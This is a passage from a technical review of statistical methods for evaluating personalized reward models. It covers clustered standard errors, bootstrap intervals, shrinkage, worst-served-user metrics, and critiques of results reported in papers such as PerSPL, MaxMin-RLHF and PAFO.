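A gain that isn't significant may be too small for the test to detect, so a claim that personalization adds nothing needs a different analysis, such as an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses in advance a difference too small to matter, such as one point, and checks whether the whole confidence interval for the gain lies within that distance of zero. If the true gain is zero and d is 0.2, the test needs about 17,000 comparisons for 80% power. It needs far fewer when the models rarely disagree. If removing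 the user terms changes which response wins in only 1% of comparisons, accuracy can't change by more than a point.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines equivalence tests with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. An evaluator of personalization could run a similar null test by training the population model twice with different random seeds. The difference between the two copies shows how large a gain can appear without personalization.

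### Comparisons from the same person are not independent

The numbers above assume independent comparisons, but one person's comparisons have that person's tastes in common. If personalization helps someone, it will tend to help on many of their choices. For m users with n test comparisons each, the variance of the average gain is

(1/m) [V_between + V_within / n]

V_between is the variance of the users' true gains, and V_within is the variance of single results around their own user's true gain. Their sum is d − δ².

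Suppose d is 0.2, the average gain is 2 points, and true gains vary between users with a standard deviation of 5 points. Then V_between is 0.05² = 0.0025 and V_within is about 0.197. With 38 users and 15 comparisons each, the standard error is 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.9 points an evaluator would get by treating all 570 comparisons as independent. With 1,000 comparisons from each user, the standard error falls to 0.84 points, but treating the comparisons as independent would give 0.23. More comparisons from these 38 users could never bring the standard error below √(0.0025/38), or 0.81 points.

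Clustering therefore matters most for datasets like Reddit TL;DR, where a few labelers judged thousands of pairs each. Cai and colleagues tested on 20 unseen labelers at a time and measured a gain of 1.2 points. If true gains had the same 5-point spread among labelers, the standard error would be at least 1.1 points, no matter how many comparisons each labeler supplied.

Miller measured how clustering affects standard errors on ordinary benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated without accounting for clustering. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which includes each question in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines for language models report standard errors 40% to 60%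 too small, so correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

Shared prompts create a second kind of clustering. In the Community Alignment dataset, for example, one unusual pair of responses can shift the results of everyone who judged it. Analyzing the data by user doesn't account for this, so the evaluator also has to treat the prompts as a sample, for instance by resampling both users and prompts.

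### Many users, or many comparisons from each

The same two variances appear in the error bound that Barreto and colleagues derive for data from m raters with n comparisons each. For a fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, the gap between its average loss on the sample and its average loss in the population is, with 95% probability, at most

(1/(3m)) [c + √(c² + 18cm (V_between + V_within / n))], with c = ln 40 ≈ 3.7

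When m is large, the bound is close to 2.7 × √((V_between + V_within/n)/m), or 2.7 standard errors, where the variances are those of the loss instead of the gain. It is wider than the usual 1.96 standard errors because it holds for any distribution of losses and any number of raters.

Barreto and colleagues point out that, for a fixed total of k comparisons, the bound is smallest when each of k raters provides one. This design is best for estimating an average across raters but useless for evaluating results for individuals. The next table shows different ways to divide 3,900 test comparisons among raters, with the same variances as before.

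| Users | Comparisons each | Standard error of the average gain | Standard error of one user's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,900 | 1 | 0.7 points | 44 points |
| 260 | 15 | 0.8 | 11 |
| 78 | 50 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| 13 | 300 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 975 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

With a fixed budget, collecting 50 comparisons per user instead of one barely widens the error on the average across users. Learning whether a particular person benefits by a few points requires several hundred comparisons from that person, which limits the evaluation to a handful of people.

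The table leaves out the support sets. If each user must first supply s comparisons for adaptation, a fixed total effort gives the most precise average when

n = √(s × V_within / V_between)

Given the variances above, the best number of test comparisons per user is about 49 with a support set of 30 and 28 with a support set of 10. This number falls as users differ more in how much they gain.

### Choosing an analysis

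The simplest analysis of an average over users computes one gain g_u per user, then divides the standard deviation of these gains by √m, where m is the number of users, to get the standard error. This accounts for the dependence between one user's comparisons, since they all go into the same g_u.

Resampling users, often called a cluster bootstrap, also gives confidence intervals for more complicated measures, such as a median gain or the share of the gap to the accuracy ceiling that a model closes. The evaluator draws m users at random with replacement, keeps all the comparisons of each user drawn, recalculates the measure and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

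For an average over comparisons, a clustered standard error needs only one calculation. If D_ui is +1, −1 or 0 for user u's comparison i, D̄ is the average of all N of them, and the inner sum covers one user's comparisons,

standard error = (1/N) √(Σ_u (Σ_i (D_ui − D̄))²)

One person's deviations add up before the squaring, so a user whose results all point the same way counts as a single large deviation.

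Both methods need a reasonable number of users. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, and in other experiments they found the same for bootstrap intervals. Only a Bayesian model, in which each group's accuracy comes from a shared distribution, had the right coverage at every sample size, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from that same model. In further tests where the model's assumptions didn't match the data, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

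Mixed-effects logistic regression applies a similar idea to two models at once. With P equal to 1 for the personalized model and 0 for the population model, it fits

log-odds of a correct prediction = β₀ + β₁P + s_u + t_u P + c_i

Here s_u measures how predictable user u is, t_u how much more or less than average that user gains, and c_i how easy item i is. The model handles shared prompts and unequal amounts of data well. But evaluators have to convert β₁ into percentage points of accuracy, because its effect depends on the starting accuracy. A value of 0.1 raises a 50% accuracy to 52.5% and a 90% accuracy to 90.9%. The model also assumes that user effects follow bell-shaped distributions, which evaluators can't confirm with a few comparisons per user.

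A permutation test makes fewer assumptions. If personalization makes no difference, swapping the two models' labels for any user leaves the distribution of results unchanged, so the evaluator randomly flips the sign of each g_u many times and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. The evaluator has to flip all of a user's comparisons together, or the test will ignore the clustering. Romanova and colleagues used swaps within users to compare how language models of two sizes responded to the wrong user's history. The effects differed in distribution (p = 0.0015), but the textbook version of the test, which isn't designed for repeated measurements of the same people, did not detect this difference.

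None of these tests gives a good estimate for one person. Shrinkage does better by moving each measured gain towards the average:

estimated gain = ḡ + w (g_u − ḡ), with w = V_between / (V_between + V_within / n)

With 15 comparisons and the variances used above, w is 0.16, so a user who appears to gain 20 points when the average is 2 has an estimated gain of 4.9. With 300 comparisons, w is 0.79 and the estimate is 16. On average, these estimates are closer to the true gains than the observed gains are, but they vary less than the true gains do, so their spread understates how much users differ.

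Testing every user separately can also produce false discoveries, up to two on average among 38 users who gain nothing if each test uses the 5% level. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/38, or 0.0013, and relaxes the threshold for each subsequent one. To pass the first step, the personalized model would have to win at least 11 disagreements without losing any, which is hardly possible with 15 comparisons. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false discoveries among the users it flags. *evalci* offers both corrections and applies them to every pair of models the evaluator compares, so nobody can correct only for the comparisons they chose to report.

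### PerSPL on Chatbot Arena

*PerSPL* (Xu et al., October 2026) shows that the meaning of an interval depends heavily on what is resampled. On Chatbot Arena, each of five random seeds split the 38 users into 19 seen and 19 unseen users. All five runs used the same 571 test comparisons. The ± figures are standard deviations over the five seeds, and the overall score is the average of the two groups' scores.

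| Model | Seen users | Unseen users | Overall | Overall gain over population model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward V2, not retrained | 80.3 ± 1.4% | 76.9 ± 1.4% | 78.6 ± 0.0% | −0.6 points |
| Population model | 80.3 ± 2.0% | 78.1 ± 3.0% | 79.2 ± 1.1% | |
| Cai and colleagues' method | 80.7 ± 1.4% | 77.2 ± 1.6% | 78.9 ± 0.5% | −0.3 |
| LoRe | 81.3 ± 2.1% | 78.4 ± 2.1% | 79.8 ± 1.0% | +0.6 |
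| PerSPL | 83.0 ± 3.0% | 81.0 ± 2.4% | 82.0 ± 0.6% | +2.8 |

Xu and colleagues give intervals only for the lead over LoRe, the best of the other methods. The lead is 2.19 points overall (95% interval 0.79 to 3.20), 1.72 points for seen users (0.14 to 3.45), and 2.66 points for unseen users (1.13 to 4.28).

To get these intervals, Xu and colleagues calculated PerSPL's lead in each of the five runs and resampled those five numbers 20,000 times. The overall interval therefore reflects differences between runs, such as the random starting weights and which users were in the seen group, but not the choice of these 38 people or 571 comparisons, which were the same in every run. The paper accurately calls the intervals a descriptive summary of variation over the five seeds, but a reader could easily take a 95% interval that excludes zero as evidence about Chatbot Arena users in general.

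In the first row of the table, Skywork-Reward V2's overall accuracy has a spread of exactly zero because the model wasn't retrained and the 38 users were the same in every run. This spread omits sampling error. As an estimate for other comparisons, an accuracy of 78.6% on 571 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.7 points, even before allowing for clustering.

PerSPL's lead of 2.19 points over LoRe amounts to a net 12 or 13 of the 571 comparisons. The uncertainty in that lead depends on how often the two models disagreed. If they disagreed on 10% of comparisons, a single run would have a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 4.8. At 5%, the interval would be 0.4 to 4.0. Averaging five runs would narrow these intervals somewhat if the disagreements changed from run to run. A single run would have 80% power to detect a true lead of 2.19 points only if the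 models disagreed on at most 3.5% of comparisons, with PerSPL correct in about four of every five disagreements.

Five runs are also few for a bootstrap, because resampling five numbers can give only 126 different combinations. An interval based on the t distribution, which allows for the small number of runs, would be roughly 60% wider, from about 0.3 to 4.1. A sign-flip test on five runs can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/32, or 6.3%, even if PerSPL led in all of them.

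The evidence for a benefit of personalization is weaker still. PerSPL's 2.8-point lead over the population model has no published interval. PerSPL was also trained on the unlabeled responses in 3,166 further comparisons that were not used to train the population model. Xu and colleagues did not test existing methods that use unlabeled data to improve a single model for everyone, so some of the lead may come from the extra data. LoRe and the population model, which had the same training data, differed by 0.6 points.

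A better interval would resample users as well as runs. For the LaMP news task, Romanova and colleagues drew training seeds with replacement, then drew users within each seed. The resulting interval for the advantage of a user's own history over a similar user's was 2.1 to 5.2 points. Because drawing three seeds with replacement can give only ten different combinations, they also reported a t-interval over the three seeds, which was 1.0 to 6.2 points.

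Variation between runs can be large, so it still needs measuring. In Xu and colleagues' five runs on Reddit TL;DR, with 100 comparisons per seen user, the population model's accuracy for seen users had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so even the five-run average is uncertain by about 2.4 points. Romanova and colleagues trained one model twice with the same seed and got 74.5% and 73.5%, because the hardware's calculations weren't perfectly repeatable. With this much variation, a one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence of improvement. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, the study of 21 workers described earlier, reports gains of about one point without error bars.

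### Testing whether some users gain more than others

Once an average gain is established, the next question is which users receive it. With few comparisons per user, a plot of each user's measured gain will suggest large differences between users even if there are none. Suppose two models are equally good for everyone and disagree on 20% of comparisons. With five test comparisons per user, 43% of users will show no difference between the models, and the 10% of users with the largest differences will account for 31% of the total. A reader might wrongly conclude that personalization strongly affects a small minority.

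Romanova and colleagues measured how concentrated the effect of personalization was among 323 LaMP news users, who had about five test articles each. For each user, they took the difference between accuracy with the user's own history and accuracy with a random user's. The sizes of these differences had a Gini coefficient of 0.761, on a scale where 0 means the effect is the same size for every user and values near 1 mean one user accounts for almost all of it. The top tenth of users accounted for 51% of the total effect.

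They then calculated what the coefficient would be under two simpler explanations, simulating each one 2,000 times. In the first, the history makes no difference to anyone. For each article, a coin flip decides whether to swap the results for the two histories, which removes any overall effect but keeps the number of disagreements. In the second, everyone benefits equally. Each user receives as many results as before, drawn at random from all users' pooled results, which keeps the average effect but removes any connection to the individual.

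The Gini coefficient averaged 0.791 if nobody benefited and 0.758 if everybody benefited equally. The observed value of 0.761 nearly equals the second figure, so the apparent concentration is not evidence that a minority received most of the benefit. The result was similar for a smaller language model, with 0.727 observed and 0.720 expected.

This doesn't prove that users benefited equally. The standard deviation of the users' differences was 0.323, compared with the 0.294 expected under equal benefit, and it was higher than expected in all six runs across the two model sizes. In three of them, a gap that large would have a probability below 5% if users benefited equally, before any correction for multiple tests. Taken at face value, the excess variance of 0.323² − 0.294² = 0.018 means that true effects varied between users with a standard deviation of at least 13 points. Some of that variation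 may come from topics, because a person whose test articles all fall in their usual category will have similar results on all of them. These effects are also penalties for using the wrong history, which are much larger than gains over a model trained without any history.

More comparisons per user would make the test for differences in gains between users far more sensitive. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of comparisons and users' true gains have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With five comparisons per user, the standard deviation of measured gains would be only 2.5% higher than if every user gained equally, while chance alone moves it by about 4% in a sample of 323 users. With 50 comparisons per user, the increase would be 27%, which would be detectable with the same 323 users. Identifying which of them gained would still take several hundred comparisons from each.

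## Worst-served and minority users

Averages can't show whether personalization serves some users badly or leaves them worse off than the population model did. Measures of the worst-served users can reveal this, but when each user has few test comparisons, these measures mostly pick out users who scored low by chance.

### Measures

As before, Acc_u is a user's accuracy, g_u their gain and U the number of users. If A_G is the average accuracy of the users in group G, the usual measures are:

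lowest user accuracy = min_u Acc_u

mean of the lowest 10% = average of Acc_u over the U/10 users with the lowest accuracy

worst-group accuracy = min_G A_G

group gap = max_G A_G − min_G A_G

share made worse off = (1/U) Σ_u 1[g_u < 0]

Evaluators should report each group's accuracy along with the gap between groups, because a model can narrow the gap by serving the best-served group worse, and groups can also change places. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), learning rewards separately for each preference group cut the gap from 15.9 points to 9.6. Beforehand, the majority had the highest accuracy, 56.2%, and the worst-served minority had 40.3%. Afterwards, the majority's accuracy rose to 63.5%, but it became the worst-served group, behind two minority groups at 73.1% and 68.8%.

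The share of users made worse off is the only one of these measures that compares each user's results under the two models, but it is unreliable when each user has few test comparisons. If the models are equally good for everyone and disagree on 20% of comparisons, 38% of users with 15 test comparisons will appear worse off. Even if every user truly gains two percentage points, about a third will appear to lose.

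### Minority, inconsistent and badly modeled users

A user can have low accuracy because their tastes differ from the majority's, because they don't repeat their own choices, or because the model failed to learn ordinary tastes. True accuracy far below 50% points to a systematic difference in taste, since someone who chooses at random agrees with any model about half the time. Accuracy of 55% could have any of the three causes.

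A retest helps separate them. Someone who repeats 90% of their choices has an accuracy ceiling of at least 90%, so a model that predicts their choices with 55% accuracy has room to improve. Someone who repeats only 55% has a ceiling of at most 66%, so the same accuracy may be close to the best possible.

Dong and colleagues define a minority user by majority vote. For each pair of responses, they find the one that most users prefer, then calculate how often it matches a given user's choice:

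MV_u = share of user u's choices that match the majority's choice

A user is in the minority if MV_u is below 50%. Neither Reddit TL;DR nor P-SOUPS has a minority user, since their lowest values are 81% and 51%. In PersonalLLM, the values range from 33% to 93%, and the minority user is the eighth of eight simulated users.

The definition identifies only people who disagree with the majority on most comparisons. If 20% of items are contested, a person who takes the unpopular side on all of them can still match the majority vote on the other 80%. Calculating MV_u on only the contested items would identify this person.

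It also requires several people to judge the same pairs, which rules out PRISM. An evaluator could instead look for users on whom the population model scores below 50%, but small samples would produce many false alarms. If the model's true accuracy is 65% for every user, it will score below 50% by chance on 11% of users with 15 test comparisons.

Dong and colleagues report accuracy for each PersonalLLM user, so readers can compare several of the measures on the same models. The shared personalized model learns an embedding for each user, while each individual model trains on one user's data.

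| | Population model | Individual models | Shared personalized model | GPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority user's accuracy | 35% | 71% | 57% | 81% |
| Average over users | 72% | 81% | 84% | 72% |
| Lowest user accuracy | 35% | 71% | 57% | 46% |
| Gap between best and worst user | 51 points | 18 | 38 | 38 |
| Users worse off than with the population model | | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

*The averages are lower than some of those given earlier for these methods, probably because these models had less training data.*

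No method is best on every measure. The shared model has the best average and makes nobody worse off, but it serves the minority user poorly. Reversing the population model's predictions would have given that user 65% accuracy, eight points more than the shared model did. The individual models have the highest minimum accuracy across users, but they serve two other users worse than the population model does.

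Evaluators shouldn't assume that the minority user is the worst-served user. GPO serves the minority user better than any other method does, but it drops below 50% for two users who usually agree with the majority. An evaluation that checked only the minority user would rank GPO first and miss its results for those two users.

### Why the lowest score misleads

Suppose 100 users all have a true accuracy of 65%, and each has 15 test comparisons. A single user's score has a standard error of about 12 points, as the section on statistical power explained, and the lowest of 100 such scores will be far below the average. The chance that a given user gets k or fewer right is F(k), the binomial distribution function. The chance that at least one of 100 users does is

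1 − (1 − F(k))^100

The model has a 1.2% chance of getting five or fewer of a given user's 15 items right, so among 100 users there is a 71% chance that at least one scores that low. The lowest score averages five out of 15, or 33%, and the ten lowest scores average about 43%. A reader could conclude that the model fails a tenth of its users, although it serves everyone equally well.

The lowest score also tends to fall as the evaluator adds users, so it can't be compared across studies with different numbers of users. The mean of the lowest 10% of scores doesn't have this problem, but it still depends on the number of comparisons per user.

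One remedy is to use half of each person's test comparisons to identify the worst-served users, and the other half to score them. In the example, the chosen users would average 65% on the second half, showing that no group was badly served. The evaluator can also swap the halves and average the two results.

If users do differ, the two methods give estimates that fall, on average, on either side of the true score for the worst-served 10%. Choosing and scoring users on the same comparisons makes the worst-served 10% look worse served than they are. Scoring the chosen users on new comparisons makes the worst-served 10% look better served than they are, because some of the chosen users were just unlucky and some of the worst-served users were not chosen.

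Separate halves matter even more when comparing models. If an evaluator picks the users on whom the population model did worst, then tests it against a personalized model on the same comparisons, personalization will look more helpful than it is, because the population model's scores for those users are low partly by chance. The evaluator should choose the users on one half and score both models on the other.

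Another remedy is to shrink each user's measured accuracy towards the average, as described earlier for gains. If users' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points around an average of 65%, a user who scores 33% on 15 comparisons has an estimated accuracy of about 55%. Evaluators can also choose groups before looking at the results, so that bad luck doesn't affect who is in each group.

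### Reweighting hard users

Cai and colleagues try to improve results for the worst-served users by giving them more influence during training. After the model adapts to a user, they measure its loss L_u on other comparisons from the same person and multiply that loss by a weight:

weight = σ((L_u − τ)/γ)

The threshold τ separates the hardest fraction ρ of users from the rest, and γ controls how gradually the weight changes. In the main version, ρ and γ are both 0.5, so a user at the threshold has a weight of 0.5, and a user whose loss is 0.5 above it has a weight of 0.73. This version processes only two users at a time, so whether a user counts as hard depends on the one other user processed with them.

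The table gives the results for seen PRISM users. The last column is calculated by assuming that every user has the same true accuracy of 64.8% and ten independent test comparisons, so that users differ only by chance. Ten is about half of PRISM's median of 19 turns.

| Users | With reweighting | Without reweighting | Identical users, chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.8% | 64.5% | 64.8% |
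| Lowest 50% | 52.8% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Lowest 20% | 43.4% | 43.0% | 43.5% |
| Lowest 10% | 37.9% | 37.5% | 37.0% |

The scores below 50% are almost exactly what would appear if every user were equally hard to predict, though Cai and colleagues interpret them as a sign that existing methods struggle with atypical preferences. This doesn't prove that users are equally well served, because the number of independent comparisons per person is uncertain. If each person had 15, chance would put the lowest 10% of users at about 43%, and the observed 37.9% would reflect some real differences between users.

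The effect of reweighting is also small. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points for the lowest 10% of seen users and by 0.3 points for all seen users, so most of the improvement may be general. Among unseen users, the gains were 0.7 points for the lowest 10% and 0.4 points for all.

Concentrating on the very hardest users didn't help them. When Cai and colleagues lowered ρ to 0.1, overall accuracy fell, and the lowest 10% and 20% of users did worse than with ρ at 0.2 or 0.5. This may be partly because giving more weight to users with inconsistent feedback makes the model fit noise. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a high loss doesn't distinguish these users from those with unusual tastes.

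Ranking users by the difference between their accuracy and their own ceiling would avoid this problem, but it requires repeated judgments.

### Gaps between clusters

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, try to narrow the gap between groups when training a policy. They start from GRPO, a common training method in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and learns from how each one's reward compares with the average for that prompt. Their version, P-GRPO, compares each reward R with the rewards that the user's cluster has received so far:

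advantage = (R − μ_p)/σ_p

Here μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for cluster p. The aim is that users whose preferences are harder to satisfy do not lose influence over training.

They tested it on a film dataset, where the policy had to pick which of four films a user watched next. They grouped users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
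|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |

VPL and P-GRPO have nearly the same accuracy, but VPL's gap is twice as large, so the gap adds information to the average. The 1.2-point difference between GRPO and P-GRPO is much less informative. If the test had 1,000 items divided equally among ten clusters, and the true accuracy were 75% in every cluster, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 13 points. Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009 for P-GRPO's gain in accuracy, which would fit a test of roughly that size.

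Another of their experiments suggests that the gap is noisy. When they assigned cluster labels at random, P-GRPO's accuracy fell to 72.0%, almost the same as GRPO's, but its gap was 18.4 points, compared with GRPO's 12.5.

The gap also changed with the number of clusters, from 6.9 points with 20 clusters to 26.9 with 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to a lack of training data in very small clusters. If they measured the gap between the same clusters used in training, small test samples would also widen it. They also list a gap of 10.1 points for a single cluster, which must come from some other grouping because a gap requires at least two groups, so it is unclear whether the figures for different numbers of clusters are comparable.

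### Errors towards the majority's taste

Low accuracy for a minority user doesn't show whether the model is replacing that user's tastes with the majority's or just making random mistakes. Lyu, Zhang and van de Weijer (2026), in *PrefMoE*, measure this with what they call preference collapse. They test models that answer questions about images for 50 users, including whether a user would like what an image shows. Let O be the set of questions about things the user does not like:

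collapse = (1/|O|) Σ_{i∈O} ŷ_i · 1[pop(p_i) > pop(p_i*)]

The term ŷ_i is 1 if the model wrongly answers that the user likes item p_i, and pop is the number of users who like an item. The mistake counts only if p_i is more popular than p_i*, an item in the same category that the user does like.

With one base model, ordinary fine-tuning had a collapse rate of 34.3%, and Lyu and colleagues' method reduced it to 12.3%. A model could get a collapse rate of zero by always answering no, so the rate should be reported alongside accuracy. Accuracy on preference questions rose from 44.1% to 67.3%, which rules out constant "no" answers as the reason for the lower collapse rate.

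As collapse decreased, accuracy rose from 28% to 53% for rare preferences and from 50% to 73% for common ones. Rare preferences were still served less well, because the gap narrowed only from 22 percentage points to 20.

A similar check is simpler for comparisons between two responses. Any wrong prediction favors the majority's choice if the user chose against the majority, and goes against it otherwise. The evaluator can therefore compare the model's error rates on the two kinds of comparison. But users' slips will make the error rate look worse on choices against the majority. If a user's real tastes match the majority's on 80% of items and the user slips 10% of the time, 31% of the user's choices against the majority are slips, which no model should be expected to predict.

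### Choosing the groups

Evaluators can define demographic groups in advance, and a service may have legal or ethical reasons to check them, but these groups may have little to do with taste. In Lyu and colleagues' results for ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy differs by less than one point between men and women but by 22 points between common and rare preferences. An audit by gender alone would have missed the larger gap. Lyu and colleagues also caution that reducing collapse doesn't establish demographic fairness.

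Clusters learned from people's choices follow taste more closely, but they depend on the algorithm and the number of clusters. The evaluator should learn them from training data, use the same clusters for every model and check that they reappear in new data. If each model used its own clusters, a model could look fair because it had grouped users it understands badly with users it serves well.

*PAFO* groups its 100 simulated PersonalLLM users by how common their preferences are, with about 15 in the minority group. A population model scored 87.9% for the majority and 56.7% for the minority. A personalized model with user embeddings scored 89.3% and 70.3%, which narrowed the gap from 31.2 to 19.0 percentage points.

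GPO scored only 34.0% for this minority group, although it was the best method for the minority user in Dong and colleagues' experiment. *PAFO* used far less data per user, which may explain the difference.

Even a whole group of users can be too small a sample to separate methods with similar scores. *PAFO* proposes a method that trains a specialist model for each group, then trains a single model to imitate them. Its accuracy for the minority group was 75.0%, compared with 73.3% for simply giving minority users more weight. The published accuracies imply about 300 test comparisons for the minority, so the lead amounts to five comparisons.

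Evaluating results for each user separately avoids having to choose groups and can reveal a badly served person within any group. But few datasets have enough comparisons per person to identify such users reliably.

### Average first or worst first

The aim of maximizing the lowest group's result entered this literature with Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They took it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which holds that a society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. If F_G(π) is the average reward of policy π for group G, they look for

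max_π min_G F_G(π)

with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. To find the groups, they assign each user to whichever of several reward models best explains that user's choices, refit the models and repeat. Training then updates the policy for whichever group currently has the lowest reward.

Their experiment with a single reward model shows that average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a minority group. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with opposed preferences, and the researchers varied the groups' sizes. With equal numbers, accuracy was 66.8% for the first group and 70.4% for the second. With ten times as many users in the first group, it was 71.6% for the first and 42.0% for the second.

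The reported overall accuracy for the unequal case, 56.8%, gives the groups equal weight. Weighted by the number of users, it would be 68.9%, slightly higher than the 68.6% with equal-sized groups. An evaluator who looked only at the average over users would have seen no problem, even though accuracy for the minority had fallen 28 points.

Policies trained on the maximin objective did better for the second group. In one experiment, GPT-4 preferred the maximin policy's responses to the base model's 60.0% of the time when judging by the second group's preferences and 57.5% when judging by the first group's. For a policy trained with the single reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the figures were 45.1% and 55.1%. But the maximin policy apparently learned from equal numbers of users in each group. When the single-reward policy was also trained on equal numbers, the maximin policy's lead for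 the second group was 8 points instead of 15. In two other pairs of groups, that lead was 2 to 3 points, with only 50 test prompts each.

The maximin objective compares rewards between groups, but Bradley-Terry scores have no absolute meaning. Adding a constant to one group's scores can therefore change which group counts as worst off. Accuracy and win rates don't have this problem, so they are better for evaluation.

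Later work continued to report majority and minority results separately. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) compares its method with MaxMin-RLHF as the minority's share of users varies. *PAFO* replaces the maximin goal with a Pareto improvement, in which at least one group gains and no group loses.

Putting the average first counts everyone equally and makes measurement easier. Putting the worst-served users first can sacrifice a large benefit to many people for a tiny benefit to a few, and it gives great influence to whichever group is smallest or least consistent. The argument for it is that a population model already favors common tastes, so the users it serves badly have the most to gain from personalization. Dong and colleagues argue on similar grounds that protecting minority viewpoints should itself be a measure of success.

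The conflict between average and worst-group satisfaction is sharpest for a policy that can't distinguish between users. Suppose 90% of users firmly prefer one answer and 10% another. Always giving the majority's answer satisfies 90% of users but none of the minority. The maximin policy gives each answer half the time, which satisfies both groups equally but lowers the average to 50%. A policy that can use the user's group to choose an answer doesn't face this trade-off, so a large loss to one group under a personalized model is more often due to a failure of learning than necessary to help another group.

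A Pareto standard fits this situation well, but evaluators can't apply it literally to measured accuracies. On another dataset, *DSP*, the method in *PAFO* raised the minority's accuracy from 31.5% to 74.5%, while the majority's fell from 78.76% to 78.72%, which is strictly a loss. If there were 20 groups and none had really changed, at least one would almost certainly appear to lose. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, such as one point, and test whether each group's confidence interval rules out a loss of that size.

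## Whether the responses get better for each user

A reward model can do well on all the tests described so far without improving the responses a user reads. Most of those tests measure how well the model predicts which of two existing responses a person will prefer, but a chatbot has to write a new one. The predictions help only if they change what the policy writes and the user likes the change.

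### How an accurate reward can lead to bad responses

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the service shows the user the one with the highest score. Developers can also train the policy on the scores. Both methods favor responses with high scores, including those whose scores are too high by mistake.

Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that it gives its top score to a kind of bad response that makes up 2% of the policy's output. It will still rank 96% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. But if a service samples 16 responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, it will show the bad kind 28% of the time (1 − 0.98^16). With 64 responses, it will do so 73% of the time. Training the policy on this reward could make the bad kind its usual response. Personalized reward models may be especially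 prone to such errors because each user supplies so few comparisons.

A reward can also be accurate and have no effect. If all 16 responses express the same outlook, a personalized reward model may correctly predict that the user wants a different one, but there is no better response to select.

### Policy accuracy

Training a separate policy for every user takes a lot of compute, so Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged. At each step, the language model proposes its most likely next tokens, the reward model adjusts their scores, and the response continues with the highest-scoring token. The reward model must therefore score unfinished responses, although most reward models learn only from finished ones.

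To test whether the combined score still reflects the user's preferences, they define policy accuracy. If π is the language model, y_t the response's token number t, y_<t the tokens before it and λ the strength of the guidance, the combined score for user u is

s_u(y | x) = Σ_t [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) + λ r_u(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Policy accuracy is the share of the user's test comparisons in which the chosen response has the higher combined score:

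policy accuracy = (1/n_u) Σ_i 1[s_u(y_i⁺ | x_i) > s_u(y_i⁻ | x_i)]

Rezk and colleagues compared methods on a version of Reddit TL;DR in which users have one of two style preferences. LoRe's accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% for the reward model alone to about 81% for the combined score. The other four personalized methods they could test this way scored below the unguided language model's 62% to 65%. One of them, a small separate network for each user, had a reward-model accuracy of 76.8%, eight points above VPL's, but with the smallest language model its policy accuracy was 50.0%, ten points below VPL's.

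Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of methods by reward model matches their ranking by policy accuracy. It is 1 if the two rankings agree on every pair of methods, 0 if they agree on half and −1 if they agree on none. It was 0.08 to 0.31 on TL;DR, depending on the size of the language model, and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM. The method with the better reward model also has the better policy accuracy in about 65% of pairs when τ is 0.31, and in 54% when it is 0.08.

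These correlations are imprecise because each covers only about eight methods. For two unrelated rankings of eight methods, τ has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the results are compatible with no relationship and also with a fairly strong one. The PRISM test used one comparison from each of 139 users, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about four points. The methods' policy accuracies all lay between 56% and 66%, so noise of that size would hide much of any true relationship. Response length may also affect the results, because in the published formulas the guided score is a sum over tokens, which tends to favor short responses, while the unguided score is an average per token.

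The experiments show that some methods can lose most of their accuracy when they guide a language model. Policy accuracy can detect this loss with little compute, but it uses existing responses rather than new ones.

### Pref-LaMP: comparing responses with what the user wrote

Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP with data from a LaMP task. A model writes a title for a researcher's abstract, and the evaluator compares it with the researcher's own title. They measure output quality with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between two texts from 0 to 100. For the preference comparisons, the chosen response is the researcher's title, and the rejected one is the title of a paper with a similar abstract.

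One experiment compared reward-guided decoding with putting eight of the author's earlier examples in the prompt, chosen either at random or by similarity to the new abstract.

| Parameters in language model | No guidance | Population reward | Best personalized reward | Random examples | Retrieved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
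| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

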